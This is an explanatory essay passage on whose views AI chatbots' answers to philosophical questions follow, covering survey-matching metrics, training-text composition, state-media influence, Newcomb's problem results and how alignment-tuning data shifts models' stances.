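# Whose consensus should AI answers to philosophical questions follow?

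## What a reference population is and how a match with one is measured

People ask AI chatbots whether God exists, whether anyone has free will and whether it is wrong to eat meat. People don't agree on how to settle these questions, and different groups answer them very differently. A chatbot's answer is therefore closer to some groups' views than to others'. An answer's *reference population* is the group whose views it follows, whether or not the chatbot's developer intended that. Candidates include professional philosophers, the public of one country or of the whole world, the followers of a religious tradition, and the people who wrote the text the chatbot was trained on.

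Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, appealed to two of these groups in a September 2025 interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). When Carlson asked whom OpenAI had consulted in deciding how ChatGPT should handle moral questions, Altman said the company had consulted "hundreds of moral philosophers". He later said that ChatGPT should reflect "that weighted average or whatever of humanity's moral view".

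The two remarks can be reconciled. The philosophers advised on a written set of rules, which OpenAI calls the Model Spec, and the average describes what Altman would like the rules to achieve. But philosophers and humanity are different populations, and where they disagree, a model's answer cannot follow both. The second remark also involves two populations, since Altman wanted the model to reflect OpenAI's users for now and humanity eventually, and ChatGPT's users are not a random sample of humanity. He did not say what the weights were. When Carlson asked whether he would be comfortable with an AI that opposed gay marriage as much as most Africans do, Altman half agreed and then switched to another principle, that users should be free to hold such a view and the AI should not tell them they are wrong.

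Altman also distinguished between a *base model* and *alignment tuning*. A base model is a language model that has been through only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. Alignment tuning is the later training that shapes the model's behaviour through example answers, ratings or written principles. Either stage can pull the model's answers towards some group's views. The effect is clearest in the *default answer*, which the model gives when neither the user nor the operator (the business that builds a product on the model) has named a viewpoint. For example, a user who asks whether abortion is wrong, rather than asking for the Catholic view of it, leaves the choice of reference population to the system.

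A model may not give the same default answer every time. It computes a probability for each possible next token and usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so a hundred people who ask the same question may get several different answers. The model's *answer distribution* is the share of its answers that take each possible position. Populations also have answer distributions, and pollsters have measured many of them.

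### The existence of God, put to philosophers and to the public

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey polled professional philosophers on the central questions of their field, including one about God. Of those who answered that question, 66.9% accepted or leaned toward atheism, 18.9% accepted or leaned toward theism, and 14.0% gave some other answer. By contrast, Gallup's *Belief in Five Spiritual Entities Edges Down to New Lows* (2023) reports that 74% of US adults believe in God and 12% do not, while most of the rest are unsure. Pew Research Center's *Believing in Spirits and Life After Death Is Common Around the World* (2025) gives a median of 83% believers across 35 countries.

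So a model that follows the majority of philosophers will answer that God does not exist, while one that follows the majority of Americans, or of people in most countries, will answer that God does. Differences in wording do not explain this disagreement. Gallup found that belief among Americans rises seven points, to 81%, when the pollster does not offer "unsure" as an option, but the believing shares of the two groups differ by 55 points.

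The world figure is harder to interpret than the American one. A median across countries counts each country once, so India, where 97% believe, counts as much as the Netherlands, where about half do. Counting each person once would give India far more weight. Altman's unspecified weights raise the same problem. The wording of the question also varied. Pew's translators used words such as Allah and Dios in countries with Abrahamic traditions, and in East Asia they looked for the most generic word for "god" they could find, so respondents in Tokyo and Ankara may not have been answering the same question.

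### The majority answer and the spread of answers

Once a developer has chosen a population, the model could follow it by giving the majority answer every time or by giving each answer about as often as people in the population do.

Take a population that splits 60/40 on a yes-or-no question. A model that always answers yes agrees with the majority, but none of its answers ever represents the other 40%. Total variation distance is the simplest measure of how far it misses. It is half the sum of the gaps between the two sets of shares:

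$$TV(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i |p_i-q_i| = \tfrac12\left(|1-0.6|+|0-0.4|\right)=0.4$$

A model that flips a fair coin misses by only 0.1, so on this measure random guessing scores better than always giving the majority's answer. The same happens with real surveys. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) reports both baselines for questions on politics, cultural values and taste in books. Placing all the weight on a group's most popular answer missed the group's true distribution by about 0.71 on average, while placing equal weight on every option missed by 0.36.

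Neither aim is obviously right. If a model reproduced the spread by picking each answer at random, six users in ten would hear "yes" and four would hear "no", and it is hard to see how that would help any of them. A model can also state the spread in a single reply, by saying that the population divides 60/40. Altman's "weighted average" could mean any of these.

In practice, models tend to give one answer, and it is not always the majority's. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, asked a model from the AI company Anthropic whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%. The share of people who chose the economy was 41.2% in the United States, 48.67% in Turkey and 83.08% in Russia. *Narrowing* is the tendency of a model's answers to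 vary less than the views of the people they are compared with, and it persists in recent systems. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a questionnaire on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. The models differed from one another less than people do, and each gave much the same answers every time.

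### Two distance measures

Total variation ignores the order of the answers. Many survey questions offer a scale, such as four steps from "a great deal" to "not at all". If everyone in a population picks "a great deal", total variation gives the same distance for a model that picks the next step down as for one that picks "not at all", even though the first model's answer is much closer to the population's.

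Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, chose a measure that respects the order. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew polls of American adults and put each one to nine language models. For every option letter they read off the probability that the model would produce that letter next. They set the refusal option aside, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and treated the result as the model's answer distribution. They then compared it with the public's by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work that turns one distribution into the other, where moving a share of the answers by one step costs that share. For ordered options, with $F_P(k)$ the share of $P$ that falls on the first $k$ of $N$ options, the distance and the score are

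$$W(P,Q)=\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\left|F_P(k)-F_Q(k)\right|,\qquad \text{score}=1-\frac{W(P,Q)}{N-1}$$

Dividing by $N-1$, the largest distance possible, keeps the score between 0 and 1. The reported figure is the average over all questions.

Durmus and colleagues carried the method beyond the United States in the same year. They drew 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and from the World Values Survey, a survey of morals and beliefs that has run since 1981 in more than 100 countries. Their score is one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares each distribution with the midpoint $M$ of the two:

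$$d_{JS}(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}},\qquad m_i=\tfrac12(p_i+q_i)$$

For the model that always says yes to a 60/40 question, the midpoint is (0.8, 0.2). The first sum is 0.32 and the second is 0.15. Their average is 0.24, and the square root of that is 0.49, which gives a score of 0.51. The Wasserstein score is 0.6, because there are two options and the gap after the first is 0.4. The table compares these results with a few other cases. Its last row compares philosophers with American adults on God, treating "other" and "unsure" as a middle step between belief and disbelief. This is a simplification, since few of the philosophers' "other" answers were plain agnosticism.

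| Population | Compared with | Total variation | Wasserstein score | Jensen-Shannon score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% yes, 40% no | a model that always says yes | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 60% yes, 40% no | a model that flips a coin | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| all "a great deal" | a model one step down | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| all "a great deal" | a model at "not at all" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| US adults on God | philosophers on God | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

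The right measure for a philosophical question depends on whether its answers form a scale, as degrees of confidence in free will do. Deontology, consequentialism and virtue ethics have no natural order, so a Wasserstein score for them would depend on the order in which they were listed. The Jensen-Shannon distance is safer for questions of that kind.

A model can also get a high score without favouring any answer. Suppose a population puts 10%, 40%, 40% and 10% on the four steps of a scale. A model that puts 25% on each step gets a Wasserstein score of 0.90. For comparison, the highest average score in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) was GPT-5's 0.862, over the 66 countries and regions in the latest wave of the World Values Survey. The scores also varied little between countries. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.897 with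 the United States, near the top of the range, and 0.786 with Egypt, near the bottom. Liu and colleagues therefore added a baseline, the score that the average human distribution gets with each country, which changed how some of the models' scores were judged. DeepSeek-R1's raw score with Mongolia, for example, was high, but the human average scored higher.

Both measures from the two 2023 papers remain in use. Liu and colleagues used the Wasserstein score unchanged. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) uses the Jensen-Shannon distance on the questions that Durmus and colleagues collected, but its selection and procedure make its values incomparable with earlier ones. Neither measure has become a standard. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists 25 studies that gave standard surveys to language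 models. Two used the Wasserstein distance, one used Jensen-Shannon, five used plain accuracy, and the rest used other measures or made no numerical comparison with people. In Libovický's own tests, two popular measures, mean squared difference and Kullback-Leibler divergence, correlated at only 0.47. Whether a model "matches" a country may therefore depend on the measure used.

### What can spoil the measurement

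The choice of formula probably matters less than how a researcher gets a distribution out of the model. Meister and colleagues told a model a biased coin's chance of heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities it assigned to "H" and "T" were far from the stated odds. The same model came much closer when asked to write out thirty flips in a row or to state the odds. The researchers found the same gap when they asked models to answer surveys as members of particular demographic groups. GPT-4's token probabilities differed from the groups' distributions by 0.55, which is worse than uniform guessing. The difference fell to 0.28 with thirty written samples and to 0.23 when the model stated the distribution in words.

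Many researchers, including Liu and colleagues, now ask the model to state percentages. This solves the technical problem but changes what the test measures. A model that can report that 74% of Americans believe in God has information about Americans, but its reply to a user who asks whether God exists may match the views of a different group. A stated distribution is therefore weak evidence of a model's reference population unless someone also checks the model's replies.

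Sampling settings also affect how closely a model's answers match a population's. Before the model draws its next token, a setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities by raising each to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. A 60/40 split becomes roughly 69/31 at a temperature of 0.5. At zero the model always gives the likelier answer, so its output no longer shows the spread in its probabilities. Libovický had the model Mistral reason before answering questions from the World Values Survey, then compared its answers with those of Americans by mean squared difference. With random sampling the difference was 0.022, about the same as between two Western countries. When the same model answered the same questions by always taking the likeliest next token, the difference was 0.188, compared with 0.069 between Germany and Iran, the most distant pair of countries in his comparison.

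The question format also affects the measured match. Surveys force a model to choose an option, but ordinary chatbot use does not. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, notes that forced choice changes models' answers but that earlier studies disagree about the direction. It cites spot checks in which five of six free-text answers from GPT-4 favoured neither pole. If that is typical, some of the lean that multiple-choice tests detect may never reach users. Agree-or-disagree questions add another distortion, because models tend to agree with whatever the statement is. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political bias, ran some of its tests in open text for this reason. But open-text answers can show *omissive bias*, which means leaving out a perspective relevant to the question. For example, an otherwise balanced essay on God might never mention Hindu conceptions of the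 divine. Counting option letters can't detect this kind of omission.

Refusals can make a match score misleading in a way that is harder to notice. Santurkar and colleagues removed the refusal option before computing their scores and compared refusal rates separately, which is sensible as long as readers look at both numbers. If a model declines to say whether God exists 95 times in 100 and answers no the other five, its answer distribution after rescaling is 100% atheist, even though nearly all of its users would have seen it take no position.

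Question wording affects people's and models' answers differently. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as stand-ins for survey respondents, collects earlier results on this. Models' answers depend strongly on the order and labels of the options. Correcting for this moves the answers towards a uniform spread, which suggests that some apparent opinions were partly a preference for a letter or position. Models' answers also shift with changes of wording that don't change people's answers. These effects don't always invalidate a study's results. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with shuffled options and different prompt templates, and their results held.

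Researchers often add a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a member of some group. This may not make that group the model's reference population, because the answers can be a caricature of the group's views. Durmus and colleagues asked a model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. Without a persona, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. When asked how someone from Russia would answer, it gave "morally unacceptable" 73.9% and "morally acceptable" 0.5%. Among actual Russian respondents, about 31% chose "morally unacceptable" and 42.1% chose "morally acceptable". Persona prompts may also misrepresent philosophers. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that the prompt "You are a philosopher." moved their models towards a spiritualist account of reality, whereas 51.9% of the philosophers in the PhilPapers Survey accept or lean toward physicalism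 about the mind.

The usual measures treat each question separately, so a model can score perfectly on every question and still not match the population. Imagine a population in which half the people believe in God and in an immaterial soul, and the other half believe in neither. A model that answered both questions by coin flip would match the population exactly on each, but half of its runs would combine the answers in a way that nobody in the population does. Libovický's measure detects this by computing how strongly the answers to each pair of questions are associated, across people and across runs of a model, and comparing the two patterns. The distance between human populations ranged from 0.64 to 0.95, while the distance for the Mistral setup that had come so close to Americans on single questions was 1.62. That model's answers were also more strongly associated with one another than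 people's are.

### Survey answers and open conversation

All of this would matter less if survey answers predicted what a model says in ordinary use. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using eight openly available models. The researchers first gave each model two standard questionnaires on values such as hedonism, power and benevolence, and ranked the values by its answers. They then took 104 real queries from chatbot logs, Reddit and an advice column. Each query came with five possible replies, which earlier research had linked to particular values using 681 human raters. The researchers computed the probability each model assigned to each reply, and used these probabilities to rank the values again.

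The two questionnaires agreed well with each other, with an average rank correlation of 0.74 (1 means the same order, 0 no relation), but their correlations with the replies were only 0.31 and 0.28. People's questionnaire scores predicted which of the replies they found closest to their own thinking, which is evidence against the possible objection that the queries and the questionnaires measure different things.

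Song and colleagues think it is too obvious what the questionnaires measure. An item about helping others is recognisably about benevolence, so the model can give the socially desirable answer, and it does so consistently across similar items. When they rewrote the items to make the target less obvious, the answers became less consistent. Persona prompts shifted the questionnaire answers in human-like directions without a matching shift in the model's replies.

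The study's relevance here is limited because it covers personal values and personality traits, not positions on God or free will, and it scores replies that others wrote in advance, not ones that the models composed. The gap may well be smaller for philosophical survey questions, which are closer than personality items to what a user might type. But the gap varied widely between models. The correlation with the longer questionnaire was 0.72 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model and −0.08 for a smaller Qwen 3. For most values, the direction of the error also changed from model to model, so researchers could not use a single correction to estimate what users will read from a survey score.

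## How web text becomes a default majority

A model's answers, in surveys and in ordinary replies, start from probabilities that a base model learned from text. Developers gather that text for its quantity and usefulness, not to represent any population, but it still favours some answers over others. The *corpus majority* is the answer the text favours for a given question and wording, whatever share of people hold it.

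### From web pages to probabilities

Most training text comes from the web, and much of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers add Wikipedia, digitised books and other collections. Some groups supply far more of this text than others. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) reports that English made up 93% of the text behind OpenAI's GPT-3. That came to 181 billion English words against 190 million Chinese ones, although about twice as many people grow up speaking Chinese as English. Internet access was also very uneven. In 2019, 98% of people in Norway had it, compared with 8% in Burundi. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that traditional publishers are making their work harder to access, while governments give theirs away.

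Developers then filter the collection. Their software drops pages that look like spam and removes duplicates, though it catches exact copies more easily than reworded ones. Developers can also train the model several times on a source they value and use only part of a source they trust less. So a page's influence depends partly on how often it comes up in training.

During training, the model incurs a penalty for each token of text, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it had given to that token, and an optimiser adjusts the model to lower the average penalty. Suppose a sentence about free will ends in "real" on 60% of the pages where it appears and in "illusory" on the other 40%. If the model gives "real" the probability $q$, its average penalty is

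$$L(q)=-0.6\ln q-0.4\ln(1-q)$$

The penalty is lowest, at 0.67, when $q=0.6$. It rises to 0.98 at $q=0.9$ and grows without limit as $q$ approaches 1. This stage of training therefore rewards a model for matching the frequency of each continuation, and a model that always gave the majority's answer would do badly. The range of answers can still narrow at this stage if pages that share a wording agree with one another more than people do.

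### A mixture of writers

The frequencies depend on the words that come before. A page that asks "Does Allah exist?" and a page that asks "Is theism defensible?" probably have different authors, and the model lowers its penalty by continuing each page as its likely authors would. An idealised formula describes the result. Divide the writers into groups, and let $p_g(a)$ be the share of group $g$'s writing on a question that gives answer $a$. After a prompt $x$, the probability of that answer is

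$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_g w_g(x)\,p_g(a),\qquad w_g(x)=\frac{n_g\,s_g\,r_g(x)}{\sum_h n_h\,s_h\,r_h(x)}$$

Here $n_g$ is the amount of text the group has in the collection, $s_g$ is its sampling weight after filtering and repetition, and $r_g(x)$ is the probability that the group would phrase the question as in $x$. The weight $w_g(x)$, which comes from Bayes' theorem, is the probability that a page containing $x$ came from group $g$. The number of people in the group doesn't appear in the formula.

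Suppose 100 people write about whether free will exists. Ninety-five write one page each, and 19 of them say it does. The other five are enthusiasts who all say it does, and they write 50 pages each. The enthusiasts are 5% of the writers but produce 72% of the text (250 of 345 pages).

Now suppose that a quality filter discards 55 of the single pages, including 11 that say yes. Suppose also that the question has an everyday wording and a technical one. Before filtering, the everyday wording appears on 20 of the single pages, four of which say yes, and on two of the enthusiasts' pages. The technical wording appears on five of the single pages, one of which says yes, and on 50 of the enthusiasts' pages.

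| What is counted | Enthusiasts' share | Share that says yes |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5% | 24% |
| All pages | 72% | 78% |
| Pages left after the filter | 86% | 89% |
| Pages with the everyday wording | 9% | 27% |
| Pages with the technical wording | 91% | 93% |

About three in four of these people say no, but a model trained on all their pages would usually answer yes. Its answer would be no if a user asked in everyday words and yes if the user used the technical term.

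Real models are more complicated than this. People often write down a view in order to attack it, so the answer that follows a wording in a text may not be what the writer believes. A model also generalises from similar questions rather than keeping a separate count for each wording, because most of the questions users type don't appear in its training data. A group's text can therefore affect answers on matters the group never discussed.

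Pages also differ in how much a model learns from them. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe models trained on old texts that conventional software had transcribed from scans. For the same amount of computation, these models achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the text raised the figure to 70%. A tradition whose books survive online mainly as poor scans would probably influence a model less than its page total suggests.

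Many chatbots also write out reasoning before they answer, and later training changes their answers. Outsiders can't fill in the formula for a commercial model because they don't know exactly what text it was trained on. The formula is more useful for predicting which way an answer should move when the training text or the wording changes.

### Old books, foreign laws and state media

If a model's answers come from its training text, a model trained on very different text should give different answers. Levine and colleagues built such a model, Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, drawn from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. The Economist gave Talkie questions from the World Values Survey, and Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026) quotes the results. Talkie's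 answers rated God as extremely important, described the model as "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain" and were more favourable to law and order than those of any frontier model in the test. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* (2026) reports that Talkie's answers about the future called a second world war unlikely and described 2026 as a world of steamships and railways.

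Some later material slipped past the filter on Talkie's historical text, so the model contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. To make a chat version, Levine and colleagues first used etiquette manuals, encyclopedias and similar books, but then had Claude judge the model's replies. After this process, an earlier, smaller version wrote its replies as listicles. These influences probably made Talkie's answers more modern, so the effect of the old text may be larger than it appears in the survey. But frontier models differ from Talkie in size and later training as well as in their text. A fairer comparison would use the "modern twin" that Levine and colleagues trained on web pages with the same design and amount of computation. They compared the two on knowledge, language and numeracy, but did not report a comparison of values.

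Johnson and colleagues studied the effect of ordinary web text using a 2021 version of GPT-3 that had received very little later training. They had it summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works whose values differ from those of most Americans. They ran each English text six times and each text in another language ten to twelve times. One of the texts was an Australian law that makes gun ownership a privilege, subject to public safety. GPT-3's summary warned of confiscation and the end of the right to self-defence, and urged Australians to contact their representatives. GPT-3 also turned Simone de Beauvoir's feminism into dating advice about what women are like, and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel into a call for immigration control. Its summaries of United Nations and UNESCO documents preserved the original values better.

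The formula may explain the gun example. Americans have probably written much of the English text about gun laws, so their writing gets a large weight when a passage is about gun laws, even Australian ones. The prompts may have added to this. One used "TL;DR", an abbreviation from internet forums, and the other asked for a summary for a "second grader", an American term. Johnson and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate what could happen and counted a shift as meaningful even if it occurred in one run of six, so we can't tell from the study how common such shifts were.

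Waight and colleagues directly measured the share of text from one group, the Chinese state. They collected about 530,000 Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 199,000 articles from an app that teaches approved political content. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset built from Common Crawl, for long overlaps with these articles. They found overlaps in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the total and 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The share ranged from 3% to 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, but stayed near the overall rate for football and the weather. The Chinese state's weight therefore depends on the topic, as $w_g(x)$ does in the formula.

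To test whether such text changes answers, the researchers further trained Llama 2 13b, an open model with little Chinese in its original training data, on Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Unscripted state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a smaller effect, as did random Chinese web pages. The formula doesn't account for spillover between languages, but the scripted articles also shifted answers in Japanese and, less strongly, in Korean, which share some tokens with Chinese.

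Commercial models showed a similar pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, translated so that they could not tell which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. When the prompts concerned other governments, they judged the Chinese answer more favourable about 50% of the time. The researchers then extended the test to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language, and put nearly 5,000 prompts to GPT and Claude models in those languages and in English. The less free a country's media, the more the answers in its own language favoured its government compared with the English ones. This is a correlation, and nobody outside the companies can test the cause by retraining a commercial model without the state's text. But together with the Llama experiment,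 it is good evidence that the text is responsible.

None of these prompts was philosophical, but Waight and colleagues expect other large institutions, including religious denominations, to have similar influence. They think it will be strongest where an institution produces a lot of text, words its key ideas consistently and uses a language that few others write in. A catechism that appears word for word on thousands of sites would meet the first two conditions.

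### Two questions about doing good

A small group can also become the corpus majority without coordinating, by writing most of the text on a question. A test from May 2026 may show this happening with *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. It favours cheap, proven health programmes in poor countries, better treatment of farm animals, and work to prevent catastrophes, including ones caused by AI. On 9 May, *The AIs seem like EAs* (2026) put two questions to ten configurations of seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. One was "If you had some money to give away, where would you give it?" The other asked for the best jobs "morally speaking". Models usually hedged on the second question, so the test added a note that people disagree and an instruction to pick an answer.

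The author scored each answer from 0, for no visible influence from effective altruism, to 3, for endorsing it by name. On the money question two answers scored 3, three scored 2, two scored 1 and three scored 0. Eight of the ten ranked global health first, and even the three that scored 0 put it first or second. On the jobs question no answer scored 0, and seven ranked work on catastrophic AI risk first or second. Seven also recommended earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate.

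The tendency was no stronger in Claude than in ChatGPT or Gemini, so the author doubted that developers sympathetic to the movement had put it there on purpose. The author suggested that the movement's answers had become a sort of common sense.

Five days later the author added a caveat that the results were more sensitive to the prompt than they had seemed. The author's mother, who gives mainly to local and Catholic charities, had asked free versions of three chatbots in her own words. Claude's answer scored 2, ChatGPT's 1 and Gemini's 0. Most of the drop came from the free version of ChatGPT, but part of it came from her wording, because she had addressed the model by name and asked what it would do with the money instead of where it would give it. Two commenters' checks supported the original finding. One repeated the money question through a service that bypasses personal settings and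 got similar answers, and the other found the same tendency in three Chinese models.

Another commenter attributed the results to who writes about such questions. Few people ask where to give money without a particular cause in mind, and those who do are often effective altruists. The commenter guessed that, after weighting for quality, effective altruists may have written most of the web text that discusses giving or careers without starting from a cause. If so, the models had given the most common answer to an unusual question. To test this, the commenter sent Gemini a message written as if from a parent whose son had just been to hospital and who wanted to help families with fewer options. Gemini's replies contained nothing like effective altruism.

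This explanation fits the formula well because it combines how much text a group has, how heavily that text is weighted for quality, and the group's characteristic wording. It also accounts for the mother's results better than the common-sense explanation does, because common sense shouldn't depend so much on phrasing. The author replied that the money question hadn't asked where a gift would do the most good, so a model could have named a cause close to its developer. That is a correct reading of the question, but it doesn't tell us who usually asks it. The explanation has some trouble with the questions about Jewish and Muslim charity. Effective altruists presumably don't dominate writing on those topics, yet about one paragraph in five or six was still in the movement's spirit. Either its writers have a lot of text on religious giving too, or the models carry its ideas over from one wording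 to another. All of the models had been through later training, so a stronger test would put both kinds of wording to a base model.

### Newcomb's problem: philosophers or forums?

Academic philosophers and the members of one online forum favour opposite answers to Newcomb's problem, so it can be used to test which group the models are closer to. In the version in *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), a highly accurate predictor examines a person, who must then take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent one. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1 million if the predictor expected the person to take only that box, and nothing if it expected them to take both.

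*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) recounts that Robert Nozick, who published Newcomb's problem in 1969, saw a good argument for each choice. Under *evidential decision theory*, people should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. If the predictor is right with probability $p$, taking one box yields $1{,}000{,}000p$ dollars on average and taking both yields $1{,}000+1{,}000{,}000(1-p)$, so taking one is better whenever $p$ is above 0.5005. Under *causal decision theory*, only what the choice can bring about matters. The money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and in both cases taking the second box adds $1,000.

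Philosophers lean towards taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 39% of the 1,071 who answered favoured two and 31% favoured one. Among the 48 specialists in decision theory, the split was 73% to 21%, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*. LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, leans much more strongly the other way. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* reports that 726 members chose one box in the forum's 2012 survey and 78 chose two. Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein collected polls of other groups. *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem* describes most of these as closer to even, with a lean towards one box.

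*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* (2026) describes tests from early 2026 in which seven leading American and Chinese models, including versions of Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and Kimi, all chose one box, the answer favored on LessWrong. This is evidence that the models don't reflect the views of academic philosophers, but it doesn't yet show that they reflect those of LessWrong in particular. Because models tend to give the same answer every time, a model trained on text from a public that leaned only slightly towards one box might also choose it consistently.

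The theories that models name are more revealing. Under functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares introduced, an agent treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would give the best result. The theory recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. It is much more popular on LessWrong, which Yudkowsky also founded, than among academics. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred functional decision theory in 100 out of 100 runs. The general public can't be the source of that preference, because most people have never heard of the theory.

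The vocabulary of earlier models had hinted at this. *Every major LLM endorses Newcomb one-boxing* tested a set of them in 2025, and a reader noticed that some called the predictor "Omega", a name that LessWrong's members use but most philosophers don't. The author agreed, but found it odd that none of the models had mentioned functional decision theory.

*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* summarises 2024 tests by Oesterheld and colleagues, in which models with more skill in decision theory, and more general ability, were more likely to choose one box. These models may choose one box because they reason well, but the correlation is hard to interpret. Among people, specialists lean the other way. Abler models may also reproduce their training text more faithfully. In Waight and colleagues' tests, the gap between Chinese and English answers about China was wider in larger models.

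Models may also be better at applying one theory than the other. *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, a University of Latvia thesis, collected 5,760 model answers to Newcomb-type problems. On average, 84% supported evidential decision theory. But the models scored 93.8% on questions that tested evidential theory and only 48.7% on those that tested causal theory, so some of the apparent preference may come from failing to apply causal theory correctly.

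Changing the stakes gives a better idea of whether the models are reasoning. One version of the problem in the 2026 tests replaced the $1 million with $1,001. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one box is now worth about $991 and two are worth about $1,010, so even evidential decision theory recommends taking both. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes. Grok worked out nearly the same figures as DeepSeek and still chose one. The author thought Grok's answer was the more principled of the two, but the calculation that supports one box in the original problem supports two here. Grok seems instead to have carried over a familiar conclusion to a case where it no longer follows.

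On Newcomb's problem, the models seem to follow forum writers more closely than academic philosophers. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* reports something similar for the whole PhilPapers questionnaire. David Freeborn, a professor there, gave it to a variety of models and found their answers close to clusters of belief he calls "Bayesian rationalist" and "effective altruist". Web text is a plausible cause, since the forum is free to read and many philosophy journals are not, but confirming this would require counting who wrote the web's pages on these questions. Later training can also change these answers. The researchers who tested Kimi made it 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct by training it in games against copies of itself.

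### What the corpus majority lacks as a population

A pollster can draw a sample of Americans, but the majority view in web text has no defined population behind it to sample. The writers behind an answer change with the topic, the language and the phrasing, so a user who rewords a question may be consulting different people without knowing it. Those writers never agreed to speak for anyone, and they can't vote or complain if a model gets their views wrong.

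People do not count equally in web text. A person who writes 50 pages has 50 times the influence of a person who writes one, and someone who writes nothing has none. Copying adds to the imbalance. Only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state media came from a known government or news site. The rest were elsewhere on the web, where a reader or a filter could easily misclassify them as independent writing. Every copy that passes the filter counts in training, even though copying an opinion adds little evidence that it is true.

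Some web text now comes from AI models. Levine and colleagues note that modern models learn from the web either directly or through the output of other models, and Talkie's listicles show how easily one model's habits pass to another. As people post more AI-written text, philosophical answers can spread the same way. Suppose people's pages on a question split 60/40, and a quarter of the pages in the next collection come from a model that always gives the majority's answer. The new collection splits 70/30, although nobody has changed their mind, and the next base model will learn the new split.

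## What alignment tuning adds to the absorbed majority

A base model continues a prompt in whatever style the text suggests, so it might follow "Is it wrong to eat meat?" with an essay, a forum argument or ten similar questions. Alignment tuning trains the model to answer as an assistant. The people who supply the material for this tuning have their own views, and some of those views reach users along with the majority views in the corpus.

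### Whose views enter at each stage

Developers usually begin tuning by collecting prompts with good replies and training the model to predict the replies, much as it earlier learned to predict web pages. The model therefore picks up the views of whoever wrote the replies, often another model. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked this process in Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. They trained copies of each base model on either WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, a public collection written by a language model. As training went on, they asked the models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion and had GPT-4o classify each reply as supportive, neutral or opposed.

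Training a small Llama model on WildChat raised the neutral share of its answers on immigration by 38 points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of the training. Training it on Alpaca barely changed the neutral share but raised the supportive share by 15 points. The replies in each collection lean the same way. Of those the researchers sampled on their topics, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. Developers use both collections to teach models to follow instructions, so a developer who chose one for its everyday tasks would also have chosen a stance on immigration by accident.

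Preference ratings usually come next. A rater sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one, following the developer's instructions about what "better" means. Training then makes replies like the preferred one more likely. The views of the raters and of whoever wrote the instructions can enter here. Some developers use a model as the rater, which brings in the views of that model's makers too.

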